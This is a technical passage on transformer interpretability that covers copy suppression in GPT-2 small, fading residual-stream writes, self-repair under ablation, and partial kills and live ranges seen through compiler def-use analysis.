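Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses a token predicted by earlier components only if that token already appears in the context. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 reads that prediction through its query, attends back to "love", and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

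The weights support both halves of this account. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. For 95.72%, a query made from the token's unembedding direction matches that token's own key better than any other key. McDougall and colleagues caution that the query test is idealised and does not fully reproduce how the head behaves on real text.

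They therefore also ran the model with a reduced version of the head. The reduced head could use each earlier token only to lower that token's own logit, and only if the token was among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. On ordinary web text, this version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output, where replacing the head's output with its average counts as 0%. This is unusually good evidence for one head's role over a range of text, and much of it came from the weights. In GPT-2 medium, the same test of the weights picked out two of the three heads that worked most strongly against the right answer on the indirect-object task. The researchers found weaker cases in the Pythia models.

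Unlike the projection, a copy-suppression head doesn't subtract the amount it finds. The prediction determines where the head attends, and the content at that earlier position determines what it writes. Since an attention weight can't exceed 1, the head can reduce even a very strong prediction of "love" by only a limited amount. On the indirect-object task, the suppressing heads lower the correct name's logit, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

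### Writes that fade

An old write can also lose influence even if nothing subtracts it, because every reader divides the stream vector by a number proportional to its length, and in many trained transformers that length grows with depth. It grows because writes at right angles to one another add to it and because later layers often write larger vectors.

Suppose a residual stream vector of width 768 has length 50 and contains a write of length 5. After division by the root mean square, the write contributes 5 × √768 / 50 ≈ 2.8 to a reader with a unit weight vector along the write's direction. Unrelated, randomly oriented content typically contributes about 1, positive or negative. If the stream's length grows by 5% per layer, it is about seven times as large after 40 layers. The write then contributes about 0.4, while the unrelated content still contributes about 1. Larger reader weights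 would scale both contributions by the same factor.

The write is still there in full, so the projection ratio would remain 1. The fading can also be reversed, because a later component can read the direction and add more to it, as layers do where λ is near 0.5. Fading is therefore not a kill, but it may have a similar effect on weak early writes that no later component adds to.

### Removing a write to find its readers

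Deleting a write is an unreliable test of whether the model uses it, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small showed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show how the test can mislead. A component writes x, which normally equals some input u, and a later component writes f, so the result is y = x + f. The later component may erase x, with f = −x, or act as a backup that writes u only if x is missing. With u = 2, the cases are as follows.

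| Later component | Run | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Ordinary | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Eraser | x deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup | x deleted | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting x doesn't change the result in either case, although on an ordinary run x contributes all of the result with the backup and none of it with the eraser.

McGrath and colleagues found both behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how later layers' contributions to the top token's logit changed. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later attention layers contributed more and late MLP layers subtracted less. Together these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. The model was trained without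 dropout, which randomly deletes parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of such *self-repair*.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary training text in several families of models. Repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that deleting a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. Some of it needs no response from any component, because deleting a head usually shortens the stream and so shrinks the final divisor. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the deletion, the change in the right token's logit is

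```
change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's own contribution)
```

Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplied 1 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82 instead of −1, so a 2% difference in the divisor offsets 18% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head matters most.

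Erasure accounts for more of the repair. If one head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads it subtracts 0.7x, deleting the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of this erasure, but the neurons differed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

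On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the repair to head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, which have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The backup name movers instead attend less to a name when the earlier name movers have already copied it. In def-use terms, the backups read the name movers' write, and reading it makes them less active. Deleting that write affects the backups but barely changes the model's answer.

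*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads take over when the main name movers are deleted. Deleting all three main name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their ordinary outputs reduced the preference by a further 0.57.

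One paper proves that no score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of deleting it alone can always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Its method deletes each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. The method separated known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Across four other kinds of test, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the method is much less reliable outside this circuit.

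The final output is therefore a poor guide to a write's readers in a def-use analysis. Rushing and Nanda recommend changing a single path, or holding the divisor fixed, to avoid some of the side effects.

### Partial kills and live ranges

A compiler treats a kill as all or nothing. In a stream, the amount along a direction v at one position changes from layer to layer as

```
amount after = (1 − k) × amount before + new writes along v
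```

Here k is the fraction of an earlier write that later writes remove. At k = 0 the earlier write passes through unchanged, and at k = 1 it is gone. In the four-layer model, the median k was about 0.9 for the head that Janiak and colleagues studied. In a quarter of cases k was above 1.1, so the erasers subtracted more than the head had written. The fractions left by successive layers multiply, so three layers that each remove a fifth leave 0.8³, or about half.

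A strong update replaces a cell's old record with the new one. It would require a guarantee that k, the fraction of the earlier write that the later one cancels, is 1 on every input, and no measured component comes close to guaranteeing that. From the weights alone, an analyst can therefore make only a weak update, which keeps the old definition on the list. On a single run, k can be measured, and a small enough remainder may justify dropping the link for that run.

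The *live range* of a variable is the part of a program in which something may still read it. By that definition, every write in the stream is live until the last layer, so the term is no help here. It becomes useful if a write's live range on a given input lasts only while more than a chosen share of the write remains and some later component responds to it. The output of the head that Janiak and colleagues studied is then live from layer 0 to the attention heads of layer 2, and Llama's fully cancelled directions are live for one layer. The threshold is arbitrary, and each position needs its own range because a head may copy a value to another position before another component erases the original.

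A value in the stream can also remain after its last read, when it is dead. A dead value in a register does no harm, and the next instruction that needs the register overwrites it. A dead value in the stream continues to interfere with every overlapping feature until something subtracts it, so training can favor components that erase it. Janiak and colleagues showed attention heads clearing a direction, but did not show a later component storing something new there.
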